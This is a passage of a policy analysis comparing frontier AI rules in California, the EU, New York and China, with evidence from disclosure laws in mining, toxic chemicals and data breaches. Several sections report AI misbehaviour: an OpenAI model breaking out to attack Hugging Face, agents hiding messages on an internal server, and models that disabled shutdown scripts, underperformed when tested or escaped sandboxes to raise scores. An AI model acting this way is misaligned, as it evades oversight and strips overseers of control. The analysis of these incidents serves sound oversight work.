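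The Attorney General investigates when there is a reason to, but does not routinely supervise developers. Once an investigation has begun, California law lets the office subpoena witnesses and documents, including unredacted frameworks and internal messages. To obtain a penalty, the office must persuade a court that a large developer committed a violation that carries one, such as failing to follow its own framework. The amount depends on the severity of the violation.

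SB 53 doesn't explain how to count violations. Suppose a company's framework promises that a human will review every long training run, and the company skips the review for 50 runs. The maximum penalty is $50 million if each skipped review is a violation, but $1 million if they all count as one. The Attorney General would prefer the larger count, but there is no decision under SB 53 to rely on.

The investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach may be the first serious test of these powers. The duty to report incidents looks like a weak basis for a case because OES decided the breach fell below the reporting threshold. A court might not have to agree with OES, but a judge may hesitate to punish a company for interpreting an unclear definition the same way as the agency that receives the reports.

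Investigators would do better to examine OpenAI's written promises, because its framework had to cover security and internal use. The Attorney General would have a case if OpenAI promised a particular kind of monitoring and didn't carry it out. Investigators could also compare what OpenAI told the public about its controls with what its staff knew in May and June, though the law protects honest and reasonable mistakes.

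The Attorney General can examine things that OpenAI kept off limits to METR and Redwood Research, such as how well its safeguards worked, so the investigation could be useful even without a penalty if the findings become public. They might not, because a settlement can leave most of the evidence sealed.

### What a violation could cost

For a developer with $30 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum EU fine is 3% of that, or $900 million. It would take 900 separate violations of SB 53, each fined at the $1 million maximum, to reach the same amount.

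| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $900 million | $1 million per violation |
| Time the company needs to earn it | About 11 days | About 18 minutes |
| Withholding information from officials | Up to the same $900 million | No separate penalty under SB 53, except for required reports and documents |
| Taking a model off the market | Possible | No such power under SB 53 |

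In the earlier example, a safeguard causes a delay that costs $200 million. A company that cares only about money would skip the safeguard in California, even if it were certain to pay the maximum penalty for one violation. In the EU, it would add the safeguard if it thought the chance of a maximum fine was above about 22% ($200 million ÷ $900 million).

That calculation overstates the deterrent effect of EU fines, because regulators seldom impose the maximum on a first offender. If the company expected a fine of a tenth of the maximum, or $90 million, even certainty of being fined would not change its decision. The power to restrict a model could matter more. Suppose a fifth of the company's revenue, or $6 billion a year, comes from the EU and depends on one model. Each week off the market would cost about $115 million, so eight weeks would cost slightly more than the largest possible fine,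 and the loss would begin immediately instead of after years of litigation.

California's penalty may deter companies for reasons other than its size. A court finding that a company lied about catastrophic risk would help anyone who later sued it, and might frighten customers and investors. But this effect comes from publicity, so it depends on the Attorney General bringing a case and winning it. A further $1 million would hardly matter to a company that has already announced its own embarrassing breach.

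### Whistleblowers

Employees can discover problems that an agency without inspectors would miss. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to deal with the problem, but not reports to journalists.

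A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it a monthly update on any investigation. An employee who sues over retaliation and wins can recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

The main criticism is that these protections cover too few people. Winshell reports that late amendments weakened the safeguards and narrowed who qualifies. The act protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That covers a member of the safety team, but perhaps not a network engineer who notices agents leaving each other messages on an internal server. The definition excludes contractors, although AI companies use them for a lot of testing.

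California's general whistleblower law fills some of the gap. It protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law, so the engineer could safely report that the company had broken its own framework. The engineer would have weaker protection for reporting a danger that broke no rule. SB 53 makes little dangerous conduct illegal in itself, so a vague framework leaves employees with fewer violations to report and those outside the safety team with less protection.

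The EU's general whistleblower directive covers reports of violations of the AI Act. It protects a wider group than SB 53, including contractors, trainees and job applicants. But whistleblowers rely on the national laws that implement the directive, and most frontier developers do most of their work in California. An engineer in San Francisco can use the AI Office's reporting tool, but might struggle to enforce European protection against an American employer.

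### Checking what developers say

Even the AI Office's formal requests begin with a company's own account. Suppose the Office already had its powers in June 2026 and had asked OpenAI whether agents could get out of their test environments. One of OpenAI's teams had seen signs of trouble, but the company's leaders didn't yet understand them, so OpenAI could have sincerely given a reassuring but wrong answer. The threat of a fine for misleading information discourages lies and carelessness, but it can't make a company report what its leaders haven't understood.

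Somebody independent has to examine the systems to discover such a problem. The EU has the stronger legal powers for this because its officials can demand access to the infrastructure that hosts a model as well as to the model itself. Testing the model alone would not have revealed a hidden message board on OpenAI's network. But this work requires people who can search a large company's computing clusters for signs that its own security staff missed, and 40 safety specialists can't do that regularly for every developer.

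This is the practical argument for the EU to build its own capacity to verify claims, as Pour Demain's staffing proposal would begin to do. Christoph worries that the system could otherwise produce "paperwork that satisfies a legal requirement without generating actionable safety information". The office could choose a few claims at random from each company's report and check them thoroughly, rather than repeat every test the company runs. If a report contained 100 testable claims, five of them wrong, and the office checked 10, it would have about a 58% chance of missing all five. Over three such reports, with fresh random choices each time, the chance of missing every error would fall to about 20%. Random checks could therefore catch a consistently careless company with fairly little work, though they could easily miss one serious error.

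California has put more effort into letting private organisations do the checking. Two bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, became law in September 2026. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes them as creating a state-recognised AI auditing framework with a role for independent verification organisations. California is the third state to adopt one, after Connecticut and Virginia.

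A system for recognising auditors does not by itself require developers to hire one. SB 53 has no audit requirement, and it isn't clear that either new law obliges a frontier developer to submit to an audit. WilmerHale's advice is for organisations that rely on AI systems, a far larger group than the few companies that train frontier models, and the firm predicts only that outside audits "may become" a more important part of compliance. Some developers will use auditors anyway, including those that have promised the White House they will.

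The new laws could still affect frontier AI later. An early version of SB 53, from 2025, would have delayed compulsory audits until 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. If official recognition helps that industry develop sooner, the Legislature will have less reason to wait, though it would still have to decide what auditors may see and who pays them. Access matters because an auditor who read only company documents would have been as badly informed about OpenAI's message board as the company's leaders were.

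### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

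New York's RAISE Act differs from SB 53 mainly in how the state supervises developers. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced that developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it had occurred, compared with 15 days under SB 53. The maximum penalty would be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The company with $30 billion in revenue earns $3 million in less than an hour, so the higher maximum changes little.

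The more useful addition is a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services that will assess large frontier developers and publish a yearly report. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience examining companies that know more about their business than it does. A permanent office can also compare each year's framework with the last and notice when a company weakens a promise. SB 53 does not give OES this job, and the Attorney General would normally do it only during an investigation.

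New York's Attorney General can sue as well, so a company that makes the same false statement in both states could face two cases. But a shorter deadline and another enforcer don't help if an event doesn't qualify as an incident. New York and Illinois both use California's definition of a critical safety incident, so a repeat of the Hugging Face breach would lead to the same dispute in all three states about deception and "materially increased" risk.

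## China's advisory measures and what its developers do

Chinese developers can ignore the AI Safety Governance Framework without breaking the law or risking a fine. The standards committee TC260 writes the framework and has updated it every September since 2024, most recently on 14 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the national internet regulator guided the drafting of this third edition, and research institutes and companies helped to write it.

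### How the framework sorts and grades risks

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) sorts risks by where the trouble starts:

- Inherent risks come from flaws in the technology, such as poisoned training data, or a security hole that lets somebody steal a model's weights.
- Application risks come from putting AI to use. They include agents that exceed their permissions, robots that injure people, and cyberattacks that AI makes easier.
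- Derivative risks are wider effects on society, the environment and ethics, up to AI escaping human control.

TC260's list covers much more than catastrophic risks. It includes made-up answers, biased decisions, people's emotional dependence on robots, and foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips. The advice on loss of control is spread across all three headings.

The framework then grades a risk by the setting in which the system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used, and matches the response to the grade. A model that writes restaurant menus would presumably get a low grade, but a higher one if an electricity company let it operate substations.

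Article 55 and SB 53 start with the computing power used in training, so a covered model stays covered whatever job it does. China's method can catch a small model in a dangerous job, a case Newsom complained SB 1047 would miss. But it works poorly for unreleased models. OpenAI's research model would have had a high grade for intelligence but a very low one for scale, because it had no customers when it attacked Hugging Face. Models with open weights, which anyone can download, are also hard to grade because the developer can't know in advance who will use them or for what.

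### Weapons and loss of control

In 2024, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to design or acquire nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It recommended that developers keep sensitive data from those fields out of training and get better at tracing the end uses of AI systems.

Framework 2.0, the 2025 edition, treated losing control of weapons knowledge as a separate risk. Training data is broad enough to include the basic science, and a model with a search tool can retrieve information missing from that data, so terrorists could use models to get around existing controls. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described that edition as a comprehensive statement of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks.

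The third edition discusses loss of control at greater length. Its preface says AI already shows a "self-accelerating" tendency to improve itself, and calls for vigilance about whether the technology's pace and direction will escape human control. The chapter on principles says AI should stay under human control at all times, and calls for research into common rules on "catastrophic risks".

The framework also says that loss of control might involve a model taking system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceiving its testers, hiding its abilities or refusing instructions. TC260 cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script so that they could finish a task, and of models that deliberately did worse once they noticed they were being tested. It also cites a model that broke out of isolation and into real outside systems to improve its test score. This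 description fits the Hugging Face breach, though the framework names no company.

Within two months, TC260 added to its framework the kind of incident that California's OES had decided was not reportable. An advisory document is easy to update this way because nobody has to agree on what a company must do about each new item. The framework is also less focused on risk than these passages suggest, since the same chapter makes promoting AI innovation the "first priority".

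### The advice beside the two laws

*《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster CNR, describes what officials consider good testing. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, wants tests that change as the technology and its uses change. Companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results, and regulators would make spot checks. The framework also asks companies to build safety into every stage from design to retirement, and an appendix covers the risks of AI agents.

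| | China's framework | Article 55 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Recommends updated tests in realistic settings, with outside verification and spot checks | Requires state-of-the-art evaluation, including adversarial testing | Sets no standard for tests; large developers publish summaries of their own |
| Safeguards | Recommends measures that match the grade of risk; the 2024 edition advises excluding weapons data from training | Requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks | Requires large developers to describe their safeguards and follow the description |
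| Security | Lists theft of weights, tampering and backdoors among the risks to address | Requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity | Requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, and to do it |
| Incident response | Recommends early warning and emergency plans, so that companies can detect, locate and deal with problems | Requires reports of serious incidents without undue delay | Requires reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days |
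| Penalty for ignoring it | None | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |

The advice covers subjects similar to those in Article 55. On testing, it goes further than SB 53, which doesn't require outside evaluators or assign any official to make spot checks. But the officials did not explain which models regulators would check, how thoroughly, or what a company would have to do if its model failed.

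### How advice can become an obligation

Chinese regulators can put pressure on companies that ignore the advice. Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, told state television that regulators can measure companies against the framework, according to 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). TC260 also drafts technical standards, including the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard on generative AI services that took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but officials can use it in the security assessment that a company must pass, in addition to registering, before it offers the Chinese public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the internet regulator uses TC260's frameworks in place of new binding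 law. This approach has probably done little about catastrophic risk so far, because the standard and the assessment deal mostly with what a chatbot tells its users, such as banned political content or insults to an ethnic group, and a model can refuse all forbidden questions even if its weights are easy to steal.

New legislation could change that. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, announced that China would speed up work on a basic and comprehensive AI law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that the government also plans laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, along with safety standards for AI's whole life cycle. China has no national law devoted to AI yet, and Caixin reports no timetable for one.

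The phrase "whole life cycle" matters most for frontier models. If the standards cover training and internal testing, and the law makes them compulsory, China would regulate the stage that Article 55 probably exempts. But the phrase could also describe a law that adds a few general duties to each stage and leaves the details to companies. Until there is a draft, nobody outside the government can tell which kind of law it will be.

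### Promises by the industry

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models adversarially, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about their safety practices. Zhipu, which also trades as Z.AI, had already signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 alongside the American developers.

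The promises didn't lead to published plans like those of Western developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counted twelve developers that had published a risk framework by December 2025. None was Chinese, although the Seoul commitments include publishing one. A month later, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), from the state research institute CAICT, described defences against AI risks as still exploratory and called for a systematic plan of action to guide the industry.

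### The Shanghai framework

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework is the closest Chinese equivalent to a Western risk framework. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published the first version in July 2025 and a second in July 2026. It sets "red lines", outcomes that developers should never accept, and "yellow lines", which are early warnings. A model then falls into a green, yellow or red zone. Green means that normal precautions are enough, yellow requires stronger safeguards and authorisation, and red calls for limits on developing or releasing the model.

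The red lines cover hacking, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. The list is almost the same as the EU Code's four compulsory risks and much narrower than TC260's list.

The laboratory has also tried the method on real models. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), it found no model in the red zone. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the testers could not rule out yellow for most models on biological and chemical risks. Concordia AI ran the biological and chemical tests. The models in the study are now well over a year old. An update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), added 17 harder hacking scenarios and a method for patching flaws automatically.

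The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and its partners have also built a set of frontier-risk evaluations, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). But a research institute can test a model without having any say over its release. The Shanghai framework binds DeepSeek or Alibaba only if they choose to adopt it.

### Judging a model that anyone can download

China's leading developers publish the weights of many of their best models. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), they defend this partly by arguing that security teams can inspect such models, modify them and use them for defence. The Shanghai framework was a poor guide to these releases because its tools for the yellow zone include checking customers' identities and filtering a model's inputs and outputs, both of which depend on the developer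 running the model.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026), a companion document, addresses this problem by advising developers to judge a model by the most harmful version that a skilled team could make of it. Concordia AI wrote the document with Zhipu, so a leading developer has publicly endorsed this method.

A model might refuse to help with dangerous viruses but give useful help once someone has trained the refusals away. A company that keeps the model on its own servers might call the risk tolerable, since it can block suspicious customers. Under the open-weight method, the company must assess the version without refusals, because a single team could make it and share it with everyone. The model can be green only if that version is also acceptable.

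The document acknowledges that extra training easily defeats safeguards. Attempts to make a model forget dangerous knowledge have failed after further training on as few as ten unrelated examples. Tse and colleagues consider filtering out dangerous material before training more durable, and TC260 had recommended this for weapons data in 2024. Filtering still doesn't stop a model from using information it receives later, for instance through a search tool.

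A developer sets a threshold by weighing four things: where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can be made to do, and how well society could cope with the harm. Tse and colleagues want a "holistic judgment" of all four and don't assign numbers to any of them, so two developers could reasonably put the same model in different zones. Two signatories of the EU Code can also draw their risk tiers differently, but an official in Europe can ask each of them to explain why.

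Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of the companion document because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse, though they say they will add the risk if evidence appears. This omission is harder to defend. The evidence may well be thin, but nobody could shut down every downloaded copy of a misbehaving model, whereas a company can shut down a model that runs only on its own servers.

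### What companies did with their 2026 releases

Few Chinese developers used to publish anything about safety when they released a model. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, cites an analysis of 857 model releases, apparently all Chinese, from 2021 to mid-September 2026. About 31 of them, or 3.6%, came with a safety report. This figure probably makes the leading companies look slightly worse than they are, since a count that large must include many small models and minor updates that pose no catastrophic risk.

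In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gave DeepSeek and Zhipu a D and Alibaba a D−. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+, while their American rivals xAI and Meta got a D. Anthropic and OpenAI were therefore about as far ahead of xAI and Meta as they were of the Chinese companies.

Thorbecke describes a change in Chinese developers' practice in the autumn of 2026. Tencent published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model with independent evaluations of frontier risks, which none of its large Chinese rivals had done before. DeepSeek hired outsiders to examine whether people could lose control of its V4 Pro system. Loss of control is one of the most serious risks, and neither China's advisory measures nor Californian law required outside testing for it.

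Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The reduction may last if Moonshot filtered the training data. If it instead trained the finished model to forget, the research that Tse and colleagues cite suggests that a competent team could restore much of the ability. Moonshot also had its own reason to act. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, had reported in October on cases of Chinese agents getting out of control, including a sandbox breach involving Kimi K3.

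Alibaba added guardrails to its latest flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed. Keeping a model closed reduces the risk of misuse, but a company can also do it to sell access, and outsiders cannot tell the two motives apart.

Zhipu's release of GLM-5.3 is the best-documented case. The company cited the danger of misuse and first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings. It then opened access more widely through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This gave defenders some time to prepare. Zhipu could also have stopped at any point before publishing the weights, which it could not recall afterward.

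These are real safety measures, and several go beyond disclosure. But they are favorable examples from five companies, each of which chose what to do and what to reveal. Bloomberg Intelligence counts nearly 1,000 large language models in China, according to Thorbecke's October column. Thorbecke also reports that a Shanghai safety laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found the building blocks of a loss of control already present.

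### How much is due to the framework?

TC260's influence is clearest in the work of Concordia AI and Zhipu. Tse and colleagues cite the TC260 framework's call for open-source developers and communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks and specify prohibited uses. They take their red lines, however, from the Shanghai framework and much of their method from international research.

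The dates are weak evidence that TC260's advice influenced developers. Zhipu announced the staged release of GLM-5.3 on 14 August, a month before the third edition came out. The other steps came after it, but any of several other events could have persuaded a company to test more carefully. OpenAI's and Anthropic's breaches had been in the news since July, Chinese agents had caused incidents of their own, and the government had announced an AI law. Companies also helped to draft the framework, so its advice may match their conduct only because TC260 wrote down what they were already planning.

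Binding law abroad may also have played a part. Article 55 applies to any developer that puts a sufficiently large model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Tse and colleagues mention the duties that European rules place on providers of open models with systemic risk. A Chinese company that wants European customers has a reason to prepare for those duties even if it doesn't follow TC260's framework.

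The two earlier editions are a better guide to what the advice achieves on its own. The first appeared in September 2024 and the second a year later, yet published safety reports were still rare in September 2026. Companies may have followed the advice privately. On the public evidence, two years of recommendations changed little, and companies changed their practices when incidents occurred and legislation became a prospect.

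### Influence that outsiders can't see

Some people think China needs formal duties less than the West does, because the state has so much influence over its companies. Thorbecke makes the most persuasive point for this view, which is that the Communist Party cares intensely about control and has little reason to tolerate autonomous machines that could threaten its hold on power. A Chinese company also needs officials' permission to offer its chatbot to the public, so if a regulator phoned to suggest postponing a launch, the company would probably listen. A call like this could work faster than a written request from the European Commission.

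But officials can make little use of their power over a company if they don't know about the danger. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the internet regulator, acknowledged to the state broadcaster that China urgently needs more regular, professional testing to find poisoned training data and hidden backdoors and to measure the strength of safety guardrails. The Chinese state therefore has the same lack of information as the AI Office, despite its greater authority.

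The Party's interests also differ from everyone else's. An open-weight model that helped a terrorist on another continent would do little to weaken the Party's control of China. Officials also want Chinese companies to beat their competitors, and they can use a phone call to speed up a launch as easily as to delay one.

The argument is hard to settle because quiet, effective supervision and no supervision look much alike from abroad. Published spot-check results, a count of incidents, or a release that officials had openly delayed would help to tell them apart. California also keeps its incident reports confidential, but it publishes the text of the duty and requires large developers to publish the plans they must follow.

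Open weights make up for some of this. Any laboratory can download an open Chinese model and test it for dangerous abilities, which is more than outsiders can do with OpenAI's unreleased models. But outsiders can't test a Chinese developer's security, its internal use of AI or the models it doesn't release. If more Chinese developers follow Alibaba and keep their most capable models closed, fewer criminals will get hold of them, but foreign researchers will lose the one check that doesn't depend on what a company or the state decides to reveal.

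## What disclosure and planning duties did in other industries

The laws on frontier AI are too new, and cover too few companies, for anyone to measure their effect statistically. Data from older industries are better because researchers could often compare firms that had a duty with similar firms that didn't. Both disclosure duties and process duties seem to have produced modest gains in some of those industries. The evidence for gains is most convincing where a government agency was already collecting figures on the harm.

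### Toxic chemicals

Since the late 1980s, American manufacturers have had to report each year how many pounds of listed toxic chemicals they release. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. The duty sets no limit on releases, yet the reported total fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994, and the inventory became a model for other disclosure laws.

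The fall in reported releases doesn't prove much by itself. No comparable figures exist from before the inventory, and the duty applied nationwide, which left no obvious comparison group. Other pollution laws covered many of the same chemicals. Factories also report their own releases, so a change in how they estimate them can look like a drop in pollution.

Share prices are a better clue to the effects of disclosure. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) reviews two studies of how investors reacted. In one, companies lost 0.3% of their market value, or $4.1 million, on the day of the first disclosure. In the other, the companies whose shares fell most went on to cut their emissions most. This is consistent with investors pushing managers to act, though those companies may simply have had the most pollution they could cut cheaply.

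Later results were less encouraging. Bennear (2008) expected releases of mercury and lead to fall after the EPA lowered their reporting thresholds. In her preliminary comparison of factories, mercury releases showed no significant change and lead releases were often higher. She cautioned that the inventory may have had most of its effect early on, which a study of later changes can't detect.

Companies also improved the figures they had to report more than they reduced the actual danger. Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp, in *Information Disclosure Policy*, found that when state governments spread the raw data more widely, factories released fewer pounds of chemicals, but the risk to people's health hardly changed. A pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another, so a factory can greatly lower its reported total by cutting a fairly harmless chemical that it releases in large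 amounts.

Companies can also get around a disclosure duty in another way, as shown by a later greenhouse gas reporting programme for power plants that emit more than 25,000 tons a year. According to the Niskanen Center's *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel fired power plants*, companies with plants above and below that threshold lowered emission rates at the plants that had to report, while rates at their smaller plants rose by 25% to 60%.

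### Injuries in mines

Twenty-nine miners died when the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia exploded in April 2010. Inspectors had cited the mine for more than 600 safety violations in the previous 18 months, according to State of the Planet, a Columbia University news site. Congress then required mine owners registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety records in their financial reports. The records were already on a government website, so the new duty only made them harder for investors to overlook.

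*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners had this duty with mines whose owners didn't. In the mines whose owners had the duty, safety citations fell by about 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the other mines, while productivity fell by 0.9%. These figures come from *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, a summary by Chicago Booth, the business school where most of the researchers worked.

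The study also found signs that reporting dangers in SEC filings influenced investors. A mine's owner must make a special filing when inspectors find an "imminent danger" there. Mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much after such a filing as they did when the danger appeared only on the government website.

This is probably the best evidence that disclosure can improve safety, but it has weaknesses. Disasters make mines safer even without a new law. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* finds that accident rates at mines in the same state fell by 18% to 80% in the second year after a disaster. The comparison mines were exposed to the same disaster, which reduces this problem, but large listed companies may have had more reason to react to it. The duty also left out privately held mines, as the law scholar Woody complains in *Academics Assess Benefits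 of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*.

More importantly for AI, mining already had detailed safety rules and inspectors who enforced them. The study therefore measures what disclosure added to those rules, and we can't infer from it what disclosure would have achieved without them.

### Stolen personal data

Data-breach laws make companies tell people when somebody steals their personal data. Like SB 53's incident-reporting rule, they require a company to reveal its own failure. California's law took effect in 2003, and every state had one by 2018. The states adopted these laws at different times, so researchers can compare states that had one with states that didn't yet.

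Romanosky and colleagues estimate that data-breach disclosure laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. They used identity-theft reports that victims sent to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. These reports are a rough measure because many victims never file one, and in one survey 56% of victims didn't know how the thief had got their data.

Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, followed the laws until 2019. They also found an early drop in identity theft, but it disappeared over the full period, and they found no fall in the number or size of breaches. The result on breaches is hard to interpret because these laws make companies reveal breaches they would once have hidden, so the count can rise while security improves, as Romanosky and colleagues had already pointed out. This reporting effect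 doesn't explain why the drop in identity theft faded.

The details of a data breach notification law may matter more than whether a state has one. Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, studied each type of provision separately, comparing each state that adopted it with a weighted mix of other states. A basic duty to notify customers reduced reports of identity theft by about 3% to 5%, and a duty to notify a state regulator reduced them by about 10%. Laws that required notices even for low-risk breaches increased reports by about 5%.

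The increase could mean that people who get too many warnings stop reading them. It could also mean that warnings prompt people to report thefts they otherwise wouldn't have, in which case the laws did less harm than it appears. Vaaler and Greenwood found no significant effect for any type of law they examined, so the advantage of telling regulators is plausible but not settled.

It isn't clear that customers put as much pressure on companies as they were supposed to. In 2014 hackers stole 56 million card numbers from Home Depot, the largest American home-improvement chain. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) used 20 weeks of debit-card data from one large bank to compare 188 Home Depot stores that had a branch of the chain's main rival, Lowe's, within three miles with 114 that didn't. They found no sign that customers near a Lowe's went elsewhere, though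 switching would have been easy.

Their estimate for sales is imprecise, and a standard calculation from the published figures can't rule out a relative loss of about 16%. The estimate for the number of visits is more informative, since by the same calculation a relative fall of more than about 5% is unlikely. But the method would miss a loss of customers that was equal across all Home Depot stores, and it doesn't measure the effect of lawsuits, which can also make a company improve its security.

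### Does mandated disclosure usually fail?

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think mandated disclosure fails. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014), a summary of their book, concludes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". Their main example is the fine print that everybody clicks through. *The Failure of Mandated Discourse* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2011) blames the politics that produce disclosure laws, the incentives of the companies that must carry them out, and people's limited ability to use the results. *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2015) argues that legislators should instead decide which problems need a serious regulatory response, and then work out what would help.

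*Defending Disclosure*, another scholar's reply in The Regulatory Review, argues that they overreach and ignore the many cases in which disclosure seems to work. Bubb's review of the book, *TMI?*, treats the best design for disclosure as an open question.

The critics have the stronger argument about fine print, but the mining study is strong evidence against the claim that disclosure can't be fixed. Congress moved records that few investors read into a document that investors already used, and injuries fell. Restaurant hygiene grades are another counterexample. Romanosky and colleagues cite research in which inspection scores rose once restaurants had to display them, although inspectors may also have marked more generously knowing that customers would see the result.

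The book's criticism applies only partly to frontier AI. Nobody expects the average ChatGPT user to read a system card, and the intended readers include regulators, researchers and journalists, who are better at reading them. The book's point about politics applies more readily. A disclosure law is easier to pass than a mandate, as California found after the veto of SB 1047, and passing one can make a problem look solved.

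### Figures, readers and events to count

Disclosure worked best when readers could compare one company with another. An investor can compare the injury records of two mines, and a neighbour can compare two factories' releases of lead. AI developers choose their own tests and capability thresholds, so readers can rarely compare two system cards in this way. A law could require every developer to report the same few measurements, but the experience with toxic chemicals suggests that lawmakers would need to choose them carefully. A company judged by how often its model answers a fixed list of dangerous questions could improve its score without making the model any harder for a determined attacker to misuse.

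Measurements also go out of date faster in AI. A pound of lead was the same in 1990 and 2000, so the inventory could show a trend over ten years. A test of hacking ability may become too easy within a year or two, and a developer that replaces it can't compare the new results with the old ones.

Disclosure also works only if its readers can act on it. Home Depot's customers seem to have stayed even after thieves took their own card numbers, so there is little reason to expect customers to leave an AI company over a danger to strangers. Investors are more likely to act, but they reacted to a specific warning about a particular mine. SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential, so investors learn of an incident only if the company or someone else publicises it.

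Kesari's result gives some support to the law's requirement that those reports go to a state agency. However, he credits regulators with investigating breaches and recovering damages for consumers, and OES can do neither. The effect would therefore depend on the Attorney General receiving and using the reports.

The hardest condition for AI to meet is that the harm must happen often enough for a change in its frequency to be detectable. Suppose a mining region has N injuries in the years before a new law and 13% fewer in an equal period afterwards. The fall is 0.13N, while chance alone typically produces a difference of about √(1.87N). A common test of whether an effect is real requires the fall to be at least twice this chance difference, which happens only when N reaches about 440.

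If frontier AI caused ten serious incidents a year, researchers would need 44 years of data before the law and 44 years after it. To detect the effect of a law that halved the number of incidents, they would need only about 24 incidents beforehand, or roughly two and a half years of data. But even 24 catastrophes are too many to wait for, and with so few developers, one company's bad year could distort the result. Researchers therefore can't apply the effect sizes from mining and data security to AI, and they are unlikely to get comparable figures for catastrophic harm from AI.

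Disclosure to an expert agency may work better in AI than it did in larger industries because there are few developers. Nobody can closely read reports from tens of thousands of factories, but a competent agency could read every report from a few dozen AI companies and question each company about its own.

The EU AI Act has a problem similar to the one with the greenhouse-gas programme's threshold. It gives developers a reason to keep risky work in unreleased models, where their duties are less certain. SB 53 makes this harder because it covers models before release.

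### Plans for using fewer toxic chemicals

Process duties are harder to study than disclosure duties because regulators often impose them on a whole industry at once. State laws on toxic chemicals are an exception, because some states, such as Massachusetts, required factories to plan how to use less of them, while others didn't.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, examined about 31,000 factories and the planning laws of 14 states, and found that factories with a planning duty reduced the pounds of toxic chemicals they released by more than factories without one. They were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, such as by changing a raw material, which suggests that the plans led to real changes. Later summaries of the study usually put the extra reduction at about 30%, and report that it faded about six years after a state adopted its law.

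The effect probably fades because planning helps managers find savings they had overlooked, and they run out of easy ones. These improvements can still be worth having, since a factory that replaces a toxic solvent may never go back to it. But a law that keeps requiring new plans after managers have run out of ideas mostly produces paperwork.

Factories in both groups of states had to report to the Toxics Release Inventory, so the study estimates what a planning duty adds to a disclosure duty. SB 53 and Article 55 raise a similar question.

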